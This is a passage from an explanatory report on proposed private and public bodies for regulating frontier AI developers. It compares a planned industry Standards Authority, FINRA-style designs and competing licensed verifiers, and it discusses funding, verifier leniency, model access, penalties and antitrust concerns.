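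The plan then stalled when a draft executive order reportedly failed to win enough support within the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic. Late that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies had decided to go ahead without government oversight. The body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

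Accounts conflict on whether the authority has formally opened. The Information and Stan describe a body the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so as of early December it is safest to treat it as a plan.

The authority would be organised like FINRA but lack its legal power. Like the dealers' voluntary association before 1938, it could not compel anyone to join or stop a member from leaving, and no agency could add a rule that its members disliked. The nuclear operators' institute manages without formal supervision, but its members face a regulator that can close their plants, and they would find it hard to get insurance without belonging to the institute. The AI companies have not announced what would put similar pressure on them.

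A private authority could still be useful. Companies that signed the White House Accord have to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and common standards for those auditors would make their reports easier to compare. Thomas also suggests that federal agencies could add some compulsion without a new statute by refusing to buy AI from companies that break the authority's standards, once CAISI had approved those standards. But officials can also use purchasing for other ends, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

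### Competing private regulators

All these designs rely on a single standard-setter. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that several should compete. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. A regulator that found a cheaper way to detect dangerous behaviour would win customers, so regulators would have a financial incentive to develop better methods of oversight.

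The FRONTIER Act would also use independent verifiers. Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* argues for such verifiers on the grounds that private firms have the technical knowledge, while only a government can legitimately decide how much risk the public should accept. Under a bill in Ohio, if a developer with voluntary verification were sued, the court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. A similar Californian bill, SB 813, would license verifiers and offer legal benefits to the companies they approve.

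Competition can also reward leniency. Suppose a developer pays a verifier $10 million a year and will switch to another if the verifier fails a doubtful model. If the government catches the verifier being lenient, the verifier loses a licence worth $100 million. Leniency is profitable if the chance of getting caught is below 10 per cent. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could go unnoticed for years unless the government repeated some of its tests. Thomas objects that a government able to do that would be duplicating the verifiers' work and might as well have one body run the tests.

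The government would not have to repeat every test, which weakens that objection. If it rechecked one model in five and always spotted leniency when it looked, the chance of getting caught would be 20 per cent, twice the chance needed here. Another remedy, proposed in Anthropic's framework, is for an agency to rate evaluators and randomly assign the good ones to developers. This removes the reward for leniency but also much of the competition that was supposed to improve the tests.

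### Five questions about each design

| Design | Who pays? | Who must join? | Who can overrule it? | Who gets access to models? | What happens to a company that fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Member firms | Nearly all dealers | The SEC, then the courts | FINRA can demand a firm's records | Fine, suspension or ban |
| Hassabis's body | Mostly the industry | Nobody at first, later anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | The federal government, in ways he leaves open | The body, up to 30 days before release | Nothing specified at first, later no US release |
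| Google's version | The industry | Developers of frontier models | A federal agency, by veto | Auditors see standard documents at first | A chance to correct the problem, with penalties unspecified |
| Anthropic's agency | Developers, or a common or public fund | Developers above set thresholds | The courts | An independent evaluator | Fines, a stop on new models, limits on existing ones |
| Altman's forum | Unclear | Countries and companies that want access | Unclear, though the US would lead | Unclear | Loss of access to models or markets |
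| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Unclear | Nobody | No public body | Unclear | Unclear |
| Regulatory markets | Developers buy the service | All developers covered, though the state bills are voluntary | The government that issues licences | The regulator that the developer chose | No approval, or no legal protection under the state bills |

Critics object most to industry funding. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. It proposes keeping industry money away from the people who define what counts as safe and letting companies pay only for shared testing equipment. Thomas would instead charge the firms that sell computing power, and they would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. No developer could then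 threaten to withhold its share, and anyone running foreign models on American machines would contribute too.

The rules on membership also decide who votes. Thomas proposes that members elect the industry's governors, so that no company owns a seat on the board, and that independent governors outnumber the industry's by two or three. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. He would leave the definition of a frontier developer to the supervisor, because existing members would be tempted to define it in their own favour. Chinese developers would have to obey the rules but would have no vote, partly because their staff could not get the security clearances that some tests require.

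Access is a bigger problem for AI than for finance. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that developers currently decide for each release whether to let evaluators see a model under a confidentiality agreement. An independent board is of little use if companies choose what its staff can examine. But a body with early access to every company's best models would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and some of its findings would themselves be dangerous. It would need close ties to the security agencies, which could then gain influence over decisions unrelated to security.

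Penalties are the vaguest part of most AI proposals. FINRA can ban one of its 3,000 firms and customers will hardly notice, but a body with a dozen members might hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals and banks rely on. Thomas suggests starting with lighter measures, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, and leaving major penalties to the supervisor. He would also license each company's safety officers, so they would risk their own careers when they approved a test. That could work even where a fine is too small to matter to the company.

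### The cartel objection

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that he accepts the need for AI rules but objects to who is writing them. Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has an interest in making this argument, but they have at least as strong an interest in opposing it.

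A self-regulatory body could harm competition in two ways. Its members could write tests that they pass easily and newcomers find expensive. If a review costs $20 million, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04 per cent of it on the review, while one with $100 million would spend 20 per cent. Members could also agree to delay new models, which would reduce the danger but also let them earn more from their old models without fear of losing customers. Even an honest member may find it hard to tell whether it favours a delay for safety or for profit.

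Thomas replies that newcomers at the frontier already need billions of dollars for computing power, so the cost of a review would not stop them. Under Hassabis's plan, startups and universities with less capable models would be exempt. These answers work better for companies that train very large models than for those that adapt open ones. Thomas would require anyone deploying an open foreign model to use one the supervisor had cleared, which could burden a small firm.

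American antitrust law restricts self-regulation that suppresses competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that rivals could not use this to justify suppressing competition. In a 1988 case, a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring had helped to pack a standards meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential safety code. The court refused to treat this as protected lobbying.

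Neither case makes joint safety work unlawful. Companies in many industries write common standards, and courts usually accept them if the process is open and the standards have a technical basis. A shared test for biological weapons knowledge would probably be fairly safe legally. An agreement to stop training for three months would be much riskier legally, even though it might do more for safety.

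A private authority therefore faces the greatest legal risk where coordination is most valuable. A 2004 law limits the damages a standards organisation can owe but does not protect the companies that take part. Thomas proposes that Congress create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that would shield its members from antitrust claims.

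The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls an argument that bodies like FINRA should be abolished because they are opaque and exercise powers that belong to the government. A broad antitrust exception would make these problems worse. Both the Justice Department's case against the Nasdaq dealers and the investors' lawsuit, which the dealers settled for about $1 billion, relied on antitrust law. Both might have been impossible if that law had exempted anything the dealers did through their association.

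A narrower exception could cover only rules that the supervising agency had approved after public comment. Developers could then agree on a test or a pause if they were willing to defend it in public, but private agreements about prices or release dates would remain illegal. The three companies' authority has no supervising agency, so its rules could not qualify.
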